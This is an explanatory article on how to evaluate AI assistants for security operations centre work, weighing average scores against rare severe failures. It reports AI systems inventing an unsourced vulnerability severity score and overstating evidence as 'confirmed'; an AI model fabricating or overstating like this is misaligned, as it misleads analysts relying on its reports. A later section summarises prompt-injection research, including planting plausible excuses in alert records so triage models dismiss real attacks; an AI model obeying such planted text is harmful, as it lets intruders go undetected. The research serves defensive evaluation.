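# Rare severe failures versus average performance in judging AI assistants for security operations

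## Security operations work and how AI assistants for it are scored

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks and responds to those it finds. AI assistants built on large language models now do part of this work by sorting incoming warnings, searching logs and answering analysts' questions about attackers. Testers mostly compare these assistants by average score.

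Suppose a SOC tests two such assistants on the same hundred questions, marks each answer out of 50, and finds that both average 45. The first scores 45 on every question, losing points for small faults such as a missing date or clumsy wording. The second scores 50 on ninety questions and zero on the other ten. In one of those ten, it makes up a severity rating for a software flaw, and in another it searches for more than half an hour and returns an empty page.

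*Beyond RAG for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Hamzić, Skopik and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that answer questions using reports about attackers, and concluded that the primary risk in operational use is "not average performance but catastrophic failures on edge cases". By that reasoning, the SOC should avoid the second assistant. Alternatively, the SOC could treat the two as equal because their averages match, or judge them by their averages but limit how often an assistant may fail badly. The best choice depends on what the work involves and what the scores measure.

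### From alert to response

*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, 2026) describes a university SOC where researchers worked as entry-level analysts. The work starts with alerts such as one from 19 November 2025, when a sensor detected an encrypted connection between a machine inside the university network and an outside address. The traffic matched a signature (a stored pattern) for a backdoor whose operators control infected machines through the domain rt-guard.com.

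Sensors like this one, together with monitoring software on individual machines, send their records to a central log platform, the SIEM (security information and event management system), which also uses rules to raise its own alerts. The rules are deliberately broad because narrow ones miss attacks. As a result, they produce many alerts about activity that looks suspicious but is legitimate in that organisation.

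The next step is triage, the decision whether to close an alert or pass it on. Tier-1 analysts, who in this SOC are students, make that decision. They take the alert from a queue, read its details, look up the outside address, write down what they find and decide. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed alert may get no further review. If the backdoor is real and a student closes the alert, the attacker can continue undetected.

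Tier 2 analysts investigate each escalated alert. They know the network better and have access to more of its systems, so they can establish whether the machine is infected and what else it has touched. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports that many SOCs have a third tier for forensics and for hunting threats that raised no alert. After the investigation, staff respond by cutting the machine off from the network, blocking the domain and resetting passwords. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) takes its model of SOC work from the incident-handling guide of NIST, the US standards institute. In that model, triage also sets a severity level, and critical incidents move from the ordinary queue to a dedicated response team.

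Analysts use threat intelligence, meaning reports and data about attackers, their tools and the flaws they use, in two ways. The tier-1 analyst checks it to see whether anyone has linked rt-guard.com to attacks. Other analysts read it at length, not in response to a particular alert, to work out which groups threaten their sector and which flaws to patch first. Those flaws have catalogue numbers that begin with CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), and the number of reported entries has been growing by about 25% a year, according to *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025). Much of an AI assistant's appeal is that it can read all of this material, which no analyst does.

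### How an assistant handles the same alert

Banstola and his co-authors built one, the SOC AI Companion. It runs on the SOC's own hardware, so no data leaves the network, and uses gpt-oss, a language model whose weights OpenAI has published. The model reads the ticket, selects the information it needs, calls a tool and reads the result, then repeats this until it has enough to write a report. Systems that choose their own steps in this way are called agents.

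On the rt-guard.com alert the loop went as follows:

1. The agent searched the network logs for traffic between the two addresses in the alert.
2. It looked up the domain and the outside address on VirusTotal, a service that pools the verdicts of many security scanners. Of 95 scanners, 17 flagged the domain and none flagged the address.
3. It searched a second log system to find which internal address lay behind the university's public one.
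4. It checked the records of address assignments to find which device held that internal address at the time.
5. It looked up the device's owner in the staff and student directory.
6. It wrote a report: the machine was probably compromised, and the SOC should isolate it and block the domain.

Banstola and colleagues judged the report accurate. However, it called the domain a "confirmed" control server, a strong word when only 17 of 95 scanners flagged it. An analyst might want to check that claim, and this design allows it because a person reviews every report and can send the agent back with further instructions.

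The researchers timed themselves working eight tickets both by hand and with the agent. The agent was faster on seven, and they reported an average time saving of roughly 40%. Nearly all the time saved came from the four tickets they had already worked by hand, where the total fell from about 64 minutes to 28. On the four they worked with the agent first, the totals were about 42 minutes by hand and 40 with the agent. Familiarity with a ticket speeds up the second attempt, so the true saving is probably between those of the two groups, but a test of eight tickets by the tool's own builders is not enough to determine it more precisely.

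Other assistants are arranged differently. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) splits the loop between one model that investigates and another that summarises, before a final verdict. Assistants for threat intelligence often use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches the passages that look most relevant to a question and the model answers from them. Some instead have the model translate the question into a database query, and try again if the query fails. Human review is also optional. In Tsegai and colleagues' tests, the system's decision to close or escalate was final.

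### Scoring verdicts

Four counts describe the record of an assistant that answers yes or no. The example below uses invented numbers for an assistant that has triaged 1,000 alerts.

| | Escalated | Closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Harmless activity | 28 | 952 | 980 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The 8 missed attacks are false negatives, and the 28 needless escalations are false positives. The base rate, the share of alerts that come from real attacks, is 20 in 1,000, or 2%.

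Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right: (12 + 952) / 1,000, or 96.4%. A rule that closes every alert unread would score higher, at 98%, because it is right about all 980 harmless alerts, even though it misses every attack. It also leaves analysts no work, so Tsegai and colleagues insist on reading the share of alerts sent to analysts together with the share of attacks missed. Accuracy is even less informative at lower base rates, and real base rates can be very low. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

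Recall is the share of real attacks that the assistant escalated, 12 / 20, or 60%, and the missed-attack rate is the remaining 40%. Precision is the share of escalations that were real attacks, 12 / 40, or 30%. Raising one tends to lower the other, since an assistant can reach perfect recall by escalating everything and high precision by escalating only the most blatant cases.

F1 folds them into one number, their harmonic mean:

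F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.30 × 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.40

The same number can be calculated directly from the counts, by dividing twice the caught attacks by the sum of twice the caught attacks and both kinds of error: 24 / (24 + 28 + 8). This formula gives a missed attack and a needless escalation the same weight, though few SOCs would consider them equally serious.

### Scoring written answers

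A question such as "which flaw did this group exploit?" calls for a written answer, and the same correct answer can take many forms. Testers therefore often have a second language model grade it against a reference answer. The result is a judge score. Hamzić and colleagues had their judge model give 0 to 5 points on each of four criteria and combined them like this:

Judge score = 4 × agreement + 3 × adequacy + 2 × faithfulness + 1 × clarity

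Agreement means how closely an answer matches the reference answer, adequacy means how fully it deals with the question, and faithfulness means that it makes no unsupported claims. The maximum score is 50. An answer that loses one rating point on agreement and one on clarity gets 16 + 15 + 10 + 4 = 45, the everyday score of the first assistant in the opening example. A fluent but entirely fabricated answer can still get 5 points for clarity. The score does not include response time, so Hamzić and colleagues measured it separately.

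Some of the questions were unanswerable because the reports available to the assistant did not contain the answer. The right response to such a question is to abstain, which means saying that the evidence does not support an answer. Under the scoring rules, an assistant that plainly says it lacks the information, without adding guesses, gets full marks for agreement, adequacy and faithfulness.

With a score for each answer, there are several ways to boil a hundred of them down. The mean adds them up and divides by their number; it is what most people call the average. The median is the score in the middle once the answers stand in order. A percentile marks a point elsewhere in that order, so that 5% of answers score at or below the 5th percentile. For the two assistants of the opening example the three summaries disagree:

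| | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 45 | 45 |
| Median | 45 | 50 |
| 5th percentile | 45 | 0 |

The median is higher for the assistant with the ruinous answers, because its ten zeros could be any scores below 50 without changing the median. Only the low percentile reflects them, and only if the tester chose a percentile low enough to fall among the failures. If the second assistant had failed on three questions out of a hundred, its 5th percentile would have been a perfect 50.

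The mean and median also differ in real results. When Hamzić and colleagues compared ordinary RAG with a system that combines text search and a database of linked facts, the combined system gained 11.68 points on the mean and 4 on the median. Half of the questions gained 4 points or less, and much of the mean gain came from large gains on some of the others.

*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 papers on security agents for both attack and defence. Of these papers, 51% report success or completion rates, 34% report precision, recall or F1, 25% report time and 23% report accuracy. Only 12% report error rates such as false positives and false negatives, and only 18% examine whether results hold steady when the run, the prompt or the model configuration changes. Seventy papers have no measure in the review's category for safety and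 reliability. That category covers whether agents stay within bounds and hold up under manipulation or repetition, so some of those papers may still include measures of costly mistakes. Even so, the figures suggest that bad outcomes get much less attention than task success.

### What counts as a severe failure

A severe failure is an outcome at the bad end of the distribution that does far more harm than an ordinary error. Researchers also call it a "tail failure" or "catastrophic failure". None of the scores above measures that harm. A low judge score is at best a hint of a severe failure, because a garbled answer that any analyst would throw away can score as close to zero as a plausible but invented answer that sends the team after the wrong flaw. Severe failures in SOC work come in four kinds.

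One is the confident wrong answer. Hamzić and colleagues asked their assistants for the severity score of a flaw, CVE-2024-21338, on the standard scale from 0 to 10. The reports didn't contain the score, but the ordinary RAG system answered 9.1 in 1.2 seconds. SOCs use these scores to decide what to patch first, and an analyst who sees a precise figure has little reason to suspect that it has no source.

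The damage from a missed attack goes unnoticed because the alert is closed and nobody is looking any more. The amount of damage depends on the attack, but recall counts every attack alert equally. Of the 225 attack alerts in Tsegai and colleagues' benchmark, 126 came from someone guessing at folder names on a web server, an early scouting step, and 2 came from an intruder gaining higher privileges on a machine. Missing one of the 126 may be an ordinary error if other alerts from the same scan are caught.

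An assistant can also fail by answering too late or not at all. One system that Hamzić and colleagues tested was asked which version of a file-transfer product had a certain flaw, information the database did not contain. The system rewrote its query repeatedly for 39 minutes and returned nothing. An empty result does not mislead anyone, but a timeout like this is severe when an analyst in the middle of an incident needs the answer to act.

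The fourth kind, harmful action, occurs when an assistant's verdict leads to a step that itself does damage. Defenders cannot block everything that looks suspicious, because they must also keep normal services running. Nie and colleagues note that some simulated tests score defensive agents on both stopping attacks and keeping services running. A needless escalation alone takes a few minutes of an analyst's time, but it does more harm if a machine goes offline because of it.

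The SOC AI Companion came close to this on another ticket. An alert had flagged a possible SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into a web request, on one of the university's web servers. The agent treated the matching signature and the VirusTotal results as strong evidence that the traffic was malicious, and recommended isolating the host and blocking the outside address. The analyst who read the report told it to look at the traffic itself. The request was for an image whose file name contained "Reverse(1)", and the visitor behaved like an ordinary web crawler. The agent then changed its verdict to a likely false alarm. If the SOC had let the agent act on its first report, it would have taken a working web server offline because of an image's file name.

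## The case for judging by average performance

A SOC makes many decisions and bears the combined harm of all its mistakes, not just embarrassing ones such as isolating a healthy web server. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports that the median organisation receives about 100 alerts a day, while the largest organisations pull the mean up to nearly 1,000. The figures come from a survey of 250 security staff by Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs.

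Over that many decisions, chance variation becomes small relative to the total. The assistant with the invented record of 1,000 alerts missed 8 attacks. In another 1,000 alerts like those, chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about 3, or more than a third. Over 100,000 alerts, the expected number is 800 and the typical swing is 28, or 3.5%. The total cost is therefore close to the number of alerts times the average cost per alert, and a SOC that judges by the average picks the assistant with the lowest average cost.

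### Expected cost and accuracy

Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, gave this average a formula. They wrote it for software that raises alarms about suspicious network sessions, but it works equally well for triage:

Expected cost per alert = (1 − p) × α + C × p × β

Here p is the base rate, α is the share of harmless alerts that the assistant escalates, and β is the missed-attack rate. C is the cost of a missed attack divided by the cost of a needless escalation, so the result is measured in needless escalations. This simple version assumes that correct verdicts cost nothing.

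For the assistant with the invented record, p is 0.02, α is 28/980 and β is 0.4, so its expected cost is 0.028 + 0.008 × C. The table compares the assistant with two rules that need no AI.

| | Accuracy | Cost if C = 1 | Cost if C = 10 | Cost if C = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close every alert | 98% | 0.020 | 0.200 | 10.00 |
| Follow the assistant | 96.4% | 0.036 | 0.108 | 4.03 |
| Escalate every alert | 2% | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.98 |

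When C is 1, the expected cost is the share of wrong verdicts. Ranking by accuracy therefore assumes that a missed attack does no more harm than a few wasted minutes. Once C passes about 2.3, the assistant has a lower expected cost than closing everything, although its accuracy is lower. The case for judging by average performance depends on which average is used, and it is strongest when that average is expected cost.

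Above a C of 119, escalating everything is cheapest. Ulvila and Gaffney likewise found that, with C at 500, defenders should treat every session as an intrusion once more than 0.71% of sessions are intrusions. But the formula assigns the same cost to every escalation, and a real team has a limited number of analysts. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), sponsored by the vendor TandemTrace, estimates that a mid-sized organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts, working without breaks, to spend ten minutes on each alert.

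The base rate matters as much as C. If it were the 0.01% that Ndichu and colleagues cite, and the assistant's error rates stayed the same, using the assistant would be better than closing every alert only if a missed attack were worse than about 476 needless escalations.

Expected cost accounts for rare events. Ulvila and Gaffney analyzed a 1998 test that simulated an Air Force base's network, where 43 of 660,000 sessions were intrusion attempts. When a missed intrusion was assumed to cost 500 times as much as a false alarm, the best setting of one detector caught 72% of the attempts. The expected cost per session was 0.009 times the cost of a false alarm, and about 98% of it came from missed intrusions.

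This weakens one common argument for averages, that modest samples are enough to estimate them. A test of 100 questions estimates an average score fairly well. For the assistant with ninety scores of 50 and ten zeros, the standard error is 1.5 points. But a failure that occurs once in 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of not appearing in such a test, and measuring its rate takes far more questions. If that failure is expensive enough, it also accounts for most of the expected cost. Testers can partly solve the problem by measuring the terms of the formula separately, β on a test set with many attacks and p from the SOC's own records.

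### The comparison with human analysts

A SOC that rejects an assistant still needs people to read its alerts, and they also make mistakes. Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026), in *SIR-Bench*, compared an AI agent with human analysts for Amazon Web Services. They replayed attack patterns from real incidents in test cloud environments and had the company's own agent investigate the alerts. Averaged over ten runs, the agent detected 97.1% of attacks, missing 14 of 475, and correctly dismissed 73.4% of 319 harmless alerts, although its results by attack type imply a lower dismissal rate of about 69%. Begimher and colleagues report that tier-2 human analysts detect 85–90% of attacks and correctly dismiss 70–80% of harmless alerts, but they cite only "SOC operational data" for these figures.

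Compared with the midpoints of those human ranges, the agent catches more attacks and raises slightly more needless escalations. At a base rate of 2%, it has the lower expected cost if C is above about 8. At 0.01%, C would have to be above roughly 1,700. Begimher and colleagues combine the two rates in a score that weights detection nine times as heavily. The agent scores 0.94 and the analysts 0.86. They chose this weighting partly because of the damage an undetected attacker can do, and partly because an agent that escalates a harmless alert is usually being cautious, whereas one that dismisses a real attack has probably failed to find or understand the evidence. Their score leaves out the base rate, so a SOC cannot use it to estimate costs.

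Experiments offer firmer evidence about human error. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had 52 professional analysts sort emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Without AI, they caught 79% of the malicious emails, and only 42% of the emails they flagged were malicious.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested 51 participants, mostly from university computing courses and mailing lists. They judged alerts about logins from two cities too far apart for one person to have travelled between them in time. The median participant caught about 85% of the real attacks, but individuals ranged from about 30% to 100%. False alarms made up half of the alerts in one group and 86% in the other. In the second group, median precision was 0.33 instead of 0.80, and the work took 40% longer. Much of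 the drop in precision is arithmetic, since more harmless alerts give more chances to mistake one for an attack. Accuracy was about 75% in both groups, so it did not reflect either difference.

Human analysts are slow too. In Kohgadai's survey, an alert waits an average of 55 minutes before an analyst picks it up, and a thorough investigation takes another 75. The medians are lower, at 23 and about 45 minutes. A 39-minute search looks less unusual beside those figures, although an analyst who has spent that long on an alert has usually found something useful.

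### Alerts that nobody reads

Without an assistant, many alerts would go unread. Microsoft's *Unify now or pay later* (2026) reports that 42% of alerts go uninvestigated, based on a survey of 300 security professionals that Microsoft commissioned from the research firm Omdia. In Kohgadai's survey, the average is 28%, and 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored later put customer data at risk or threatened to disrupt systems or business. The companies behind both surveys sell products for this problem, and the gap between 28% and 42% suggests that neither number is precise.

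Still, the reasoning holds over a wide range of values. Suppose analysts read 72% of alerts and catch 85% of the attacks among them, and attacks are equally common in the rest. The team then catches 61% of all attacks. If it gives the unread alerts to an assistant that catches only 60% of attacks, and follows up what the assistant escalates, the total rises to 78%. The gain would be smaller if analysts read the most alarming alerts first. Even so, a SOC that rejects this assistant because it sometimes fails badly accepts that it will miss the attacks in its unread alerts in order to avoid failures that might not happen.

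### How evaluations use averages

Elastic, which sells security software, grades language models for its own SOC agent. Each model gets 21 prompts about one simulated intrusion, and a judge who cannot see the model's name scores the results from 1 to 10. An answer that needed a tool call but did not use one can score at most 6. Elastic leaves crashes and timeouts out of the quality average and reports them separately as reliability. A model that scores 9 on 14 prompts and crashes on the other 7 still averages 9, whereas counting the crashes as zeros would give 6. Publishing both numbers is reasonable, but a buyer who looks only at the quality average will not see how often the model crashes or times out.

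Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, included monetary cost in the comparison. They used 31 questions from a public competition by Splunk, a maker of log-search software, about a defaced website and a ransomware attack at a fictional company. The agents searched the logs and could make a few outside look-ups. The questions were worth 10,300 points in total. After a wrong answer, the agent received a hint, which reduced the points for a later correct answer. Questions still wrong or unanswered at the end earned no points. Kassianik and colleagues ran every question three times, averaged the results and stopped any run that cost more than a set limit, usually $2.10.

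| Model | Share of points | Accuracy | Runs with a refusal (of 93) | Share of points without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 96.8% | 2 | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 95.7% | 0 | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 97.8% | 0 | 77.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 95.7% | 5 | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 90.3% | 0 | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 73.0% | 82.8% | 0 | not tested |

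Sol answered the most questions correctly but came third on points, so the weighting changed the winner. Claude Opus 4.8 was also the cheapest per point, at $2.98 per 1,000, and made 603 tool calls, compared with 4,450 for DeepSeek v4 Flash. Doubling DeepSeek's spending limit to $4.20 raised its points only from 73.0% to 73.9%, a difference well within chance, and its accuracy fell slightly. The limit mattered more for some models. GPT-5.5 lost 6.9 percentage points when Kassianik and colleagues rescored its runs as if the limit had been $0.80. Larger budgets clearly improved several models' results on offensive hacking challenges, but in investigations the extra money often went on more searches after the agent had already overlooked the crucial field.

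The last column of the table is a reason to be cautious about the others. The competition dates from 2017 and its answers are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 50.0% of the points when given only the question, with no logs or tools, and 74.8% when also given the answers to earlier questions, as the competition format allows. Claude Fable 5 earned 19.9% under the same conditions, so its score of 88.4% is better evidence of investigative skill, even though Opus ranks higher.

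The averages also changed between runs. When Kassianik and colleagues repeated the test with the GPT-5.6 models in late July, after OpenAI had verified their account for security work, Sol fell from 91.4% to 78.8% of points and Terra from 92.1% to 77.9%. They do not attribute the drops to the verification, because other conditions may have changed too. Both drops are larger than the gap between any two of the top four models.

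This study counts only the cost of running the agent, not analysts' time or any damage from wrong answers. An invented answer and a blank one both earn zero, and the agent learns immediately when it is wrong, feedback that no SOC can arrange. The study carefully measures average task success per dollar, but a SOC would have to add the cost of errors itself.

### Trials with analysts

Controlled trials come closer to the choice a SOC faces, because they compare people working with and without an assistant. Microsoft ran some of the first. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024) reported that administrators with Microsoft's assistant were about 35% more accurate and took 30% less time. The company's later trials tested agents for particular jobs. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025)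 found that 162 administrators managing login policies were 48% more accurate and 43% faster with an agent.

Bono's phishing trial is closest to alert triage. Some analysts worked alone, and 56 others saw an agent's verdicts and reasons. Bono calculated the results as if the agent had closed every email it judged harmless and people had reviewed only the rest. On that basis, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and their F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.93. About 83% of the speed gain came from the shorter queue.

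Those figures apply to a perfect agent, because the agent made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the original sample, only 11 of which were malicious. On larger samples, Microsoft measured its precision and recall at near 80%. When Bono planted errors to simulate that level of performance, the gain in speed shrank to a factor of 5. F1 still rose by 48%, but recall fell from 79% to 70%, a difference that could be due to chance.

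If those recall figures are right, then for every 100 malicious emails, unaided analysts miss 21 and raise about 109 false alarms, while analysts with the agent miss 30 and raise about 10. The agent then reduces expected harm only if a missed email is less than about 11 times as harmful as a false alarm, or about 25 times after adjusting for the analysts' experience. F1 does not take this ratio into account, so it shows a large improvement however harmful a missed email is.

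The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, randomly assigned 148 participants to investigate two alerts with or without an agent from Dropzone AI. Those with the agent finished the two investigations 45% and 61% faster. The association's press release reports that they were also 22% and 29% more accurate, but Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives accuracy scores of 97% with the agent and 86% without it on one alert, and 85% and 81% on the other. Those are relative gains of about 13% and 5%. Dropzone AI is a member of the association and supported the project, though the association says the company had no influence on the content.

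A smaller study, *ContextBuddy* (2025), tested an assistant that suggests which background information to check. Thirteen non-experts became 21% more accurate and 24% faster with it.

All these trials found gains, and the larger ones are good evidence that assistants can speed up the work because they used random assignment. The size of the gains is less certain because companies with something to sell ran or supported most of the trials. Real use may also be narrower than the tests suggest. Help Net Security's *AI SOC vendors are selling a future that production deployments haven't reached* describes a report by Anton Chuvakin of Google Cloud and Oliver Rochford of Aunoo AI, which found that deployments were shallow and limited to a few tasks.

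### Unknown costs, linked errors and ruin

Calculating expected cost requires a value for C, and few SOCs have one. Ulvila and Gaffney count the responder's time and slower systems as costs of a false alarm, and the damage and repairs as costs of a missed attack. They note that companies rarely share such figures, and advise each company to use its own records. Their value of 500 was only an illustration. Bono paid participants four points for recognising a malicious email and one for a harmless one, to reflect the higher cost of a miss. In the Amazon comparison at a base rate of 2%, the human analysts have the lower expected cost if C is 4, and the agent does if C is 500. The result changes at a C of 8, so a SOC only needs to know whether its own value is above or below that.

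The argument that luck evens out also assumes that errors are roughly independent. If one flaw makes an assistant miss the same attack repeatedly, its misses cluster and its results continue to vary widely. Independent errors also average out slowly when attacks are rare. If one in 10,000 alerts is an attack, 100,000 alerts contain about ten attacks, and an assistant that misses 40% of them will miss four, give or take two. A SOC with 1,000 alerts a day would need more than three months to collect that much evidence.

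Finally, average loss is a useful measure only if the SOC's organisation survives long enough for its losses to average out. Suppose one assistant causes a loss of 1 unit every day, and another causes none on most days but has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of causing a loss of 10,000. Their expected costs are equal. For a company that a loss of 5,000 would bankrupt, the first assistant is a routine expense of 365 units a year, while the second carries a 3.6% annual chance of closing the business. A defender of averages can reply that the large loss should then include the value of the business itself, which would make the second assistant more expensive on average. Ulvila and Gaffney allow for such losses, saying that for critical systems the cost of a missed intrusion could include the shutdown of a power grid.

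## The case for judging by rare severe failures

A major reason to judge assistants by their severe failures is that an expected-cost formula needs a probability and a cost for events such as the shutdown of a power grid, and nobody knows either number well. Hamzić and colleagues take this position in their conclusion. They treat invented answers and unpredictable response times as security failures, whatever the average score. Several arguments of varying strength support their position.

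### A few incidents cause most of the losses

Insurers have the best recent figures on what incidents cost. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) covers about 70,000 cyber insurance claims in the United States from 2019 to October 2025, of which roughly 38,000 had recorded losses. Half of the paid claims cost more than $83,000, a tenth more than $920,000, and one in forty more than $5 million. The study withholds the exact mean but discloses that it has seven figures. With a mean of at least $1 million, the cheaper half of the claims account for at most about 4% of the total cost, and the most expensive tenth for at least 59%.

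Large incidents also account for much of the total loss in other data. Claims above $1 million made up 88% of AXA XL's cyber losses over a decade (*Large loss claims account for 88% of all its global cyber losses*, 2025). Among publicly recorded incidents from 2015 to 2024 in Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), the median loss was $603,000 and the mean was $14 million, 23 times the median. The 95th percentile was $32 million.

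Some of this inequality only reflects the size of the victims. According to Insurance Insider US's *Large companies make up 2% of cyber claims*, those 2% of claims account for 51% of insured losses. In NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), 24% of large companies' claims reached $5 million, compared with 0.7% of smaller companies' claims. A SOC usually protects one organisation, so it needs to know how much losses vary among organisations of similar size. Cyentia's data allow that comparison:

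| Annual revenue | Median loss | 95th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $10 billion | $2.2 million | $266.2 million | 121 |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $1.8 million | $61.8 million | 34 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | $467,000 | $12.3 million | 26 |
| Under $100 million | $357,000 | $9.1 million | 25 |

Company size explains part of the spread, but even among the smallest companies a very bad incident costs 25 times as much as a typical one. Some losses far exceed those in the table. Insurance Business' *Tokio Marine HCC flags 2025's biggest cyber losses* cites an estimate of £1.9 billion for the wider cost of the 2025 ransomware attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover.

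These figures don't measure the cost of a missed alert. Many missed alerts lead to no harm or are followed by another alert that exposes the intruder, and some insured losses come from payment fraud that may never have raised an alert. But detection affects the largest losses. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) estimates that detection and response can reduce the cost of a claim by a factor of 1,000, presumably in the best cases. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that attacks aimed directly at an organisation's own systems, which its SOC has some chance of detecting, made up 58% of ransomware notifications but 95% of the costs.

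It therefore matters a great deal which attacks an assistant misses, although recall counts them all equally.

### Attackers choose the inputs

Suppose an assistant catches every attack in a test except those that use one technique, which make up 1% of the total. Its miss rate is 1%, but if attackers discover this weakness and all switch to that technique, it will miss every attack. The 1% average was correct for the mix of attacks in the test, and it no longer applies once that mix changes.

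Attackers can also hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in an email, file or web page so that the agent follows them instead of the user's. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, describes its tests on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model released in October 2024. The strongest previously known attack succeeded in 11% of cases. Testers then wrote new attacks for this model, and the best succeeded in 81% of cases on tasks they had not used to develop the attacks.

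The same tests show how an average can hide severity. Across five harmful tasks, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on a single attempt and 80% when the attacker could try 25 times. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger, while another was to steal the user's largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom.

More recent models are still vulnerable. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running 13 frontier models. Every model failed at least once. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones too, so an attacker can develop an attack on one model and use it against another.

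*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested this kind of manipulation on alert triage. Language models decided which alerts reached analysts at a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Even when nobody tried to deceive them, the models discarded 31–44% of the attacks that earlier stages had detected, along with about 90% of the false alarms.

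Canale then took attacks that the models had correctly escalated and added misleading text to the records. Fixed instructions to dismiss the alert almost never worked. Plausible excuses for the suspicious activity worked much better, especially when a second model could see the verdict, revise the excuse and try again. Against Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small model, 22% of the attacks got through on the first attempt and 56% within eight. Against the stronger Gemini 4, 17% got through on the first attempt, and three more attempts added none. A fixed rule that let the model close an alert only at high confidence and below a set risk level cut the final figures to 30% and 8%. These percentages come from only 27 and 24 attacks, so they are rough.

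A real attacker would have a harder time, because outsiders usually can't see whether a SOC has closed an alert, and each failed attempt may prompt an analyst to investigate. But an attacker can practise on the same commercial model in private.

Older tools have a similar weakness. Canale's conventional detection rules caught 85% of attacks of types that existed when the rules were tuned, but only 22% of attacks of types written afterwards. The argument is therefore a reason to distrust any detector's test average, whether or not the detector uses a language model.

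### One model reads every alert

When one model reads every alert, its blind spots affect all of them, whereas one analyst's blind spot on a team of twenty affects only the alerts that analyst handles.

Suppose an assistant has a 1% chance of missing each of 1,000 attack alerts. The expected number of misses is 10. If the misses are independent, the standard deviation is

√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1

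so the number will usually be between 4 and 16. If instead every pair of misses has a correlation of ρ, the variance is multiplied by 1 + 999ρ. With ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation becomes

√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 × (1 + 999 × 0.1)) ≈ 31.6

If misses have a correlation of 0.1, then once the assistant has missed one attack, its chance of missing any other given attack is about 11% instead of 1%.

The number of misses can't fall below zero, so a standard deviation of 32 around a mean of 10 implies that many batches have few or no misses and a few have very many. In the beta-binomial model, a common way to describe clustered errors, about 65% of such batches contain no misses and about one in forty contains 100 or more. A SOC that tests the assistant on one batch will therefore probably see no misses.

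The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, but there is evidence that errors cluster. Tsegai and colleagues found that agents were more likely to dismiss attack alerts when their searches returned no records. If a log source stopped working, an agent with this tendency could miss many attacks for the same reason. Asking the model again may not help. When Canale ran flash-lite twice on the same 169 alerts with its randomness setting at zero, every alert got the same verdict both times.

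Adding a second agent helps less than it might seem. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together, and warns against multiplying their individual failure rates. If two agents each miss 1% of attacks and their failures are independent, both will miss 1 attack in 10,000. If their failures have a correlation of 0.1, both will miss about 11 in 10,000.

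Correlated misses matter even to a SOC that can absorb a bad batch, because several alerts often belong to the same attack. In the example of 1,000 alerts, correlation leaves the expected number of misses at 10, but it can raise the expected damage as well as its variability. If an assistant misses 40% of attack alerts and the misses are independent, an intrusion that sets off five alerts has a 1% chance of getting past all of them. If a single flaw causes all the misses, the chance is 40%.

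Canale's results show how much the extra alerts can protect a SOC. In one set of three simulations, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of attacks, but another alert from each of those attacks reached an analyst. In three further simulations, analysts received no alerts for four attacks. Human analysts are not fully independent either, since they share procedures, tools and long shifts.

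### Losses that cannot be undone

A SOC can reconnect a web server it wrongly disconnected, and it can reopen an alert it wrongly closed while an intruder is still looking around. But once the intruder has copied the customer database, the SOC can't get the copy back.

Backups help when attackers encrypt files, but not when they threaten to publish stolen ones. Resilience's *2025 Cyber Risk Report* calls 2025 the year that ransomware "pivoted away from encryption". Among the retailers Resilience insured, losses averaged $2.6 million, and stolen customer data gave attackers leverage whether or not they had encrypted anything.

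Some losses can be reversed only for a short time. Verizon notes that victims of payment fraud sometimes recover part of the money if they involve law enforcement promptly. If a fraudulent transfer is under way, a 39-minute search could cost a company the money.

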